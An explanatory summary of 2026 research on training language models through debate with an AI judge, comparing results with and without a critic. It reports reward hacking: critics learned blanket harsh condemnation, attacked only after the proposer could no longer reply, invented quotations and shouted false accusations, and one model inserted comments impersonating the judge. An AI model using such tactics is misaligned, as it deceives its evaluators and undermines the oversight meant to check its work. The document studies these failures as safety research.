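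Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained the open model Qwen3-30B with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Solutions improved in accuracy more than they did in consultancy. But in four-turn debates, the judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps, because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It would even agree with the solution in its first speech, then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

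A badly calibrated judge can evidently still be useful for training the proposer. Suppose the critic's tirades leave the judge giving 25% to correct solutions and 15% to wrong ones. The judge is then wrong about most correct solutions, but they still score 0.10 higher than wrong ones, so training still rewards the proposer for getting the answer right. Training can harm the proposer when wrong solutions score higher than correct ones, as in the example of the misleading argument. Wells and colleagues caution that their curves come from a single run of each method and that they had refined the debate prompts more than the consultancy prompts.

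In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, which also measures the judge's confidence, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

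Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate and the judge got worse at telling right from wrong. The average wrong solution must therefore have received more of the eight votes. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) saw the same divergence between wins and accuracy on ten programming questions when they only selected drafts. The divergence disappeared when they added a critic.

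The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer with a critic than without one. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer speeches and won on almost every problem, so the main runs held it to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. Carro and colleagues also describe judge exploitation as an open challenge.

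The DeepMind team measured the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient does not show how often solutions that received all eight votes were wrong, so the stable result does not establish whether the judge was well calibrated. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, its verdicts worsened faster. The critic invented quotations and put false accusations in capital letters, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply slowed the decline.

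In another experiment, the researchers trained the critic alone, with the right incentives. It learned to judge solutions reasonably well when rewarded for its own correct judgments, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the fixed judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too unlikely to change its first assessment.
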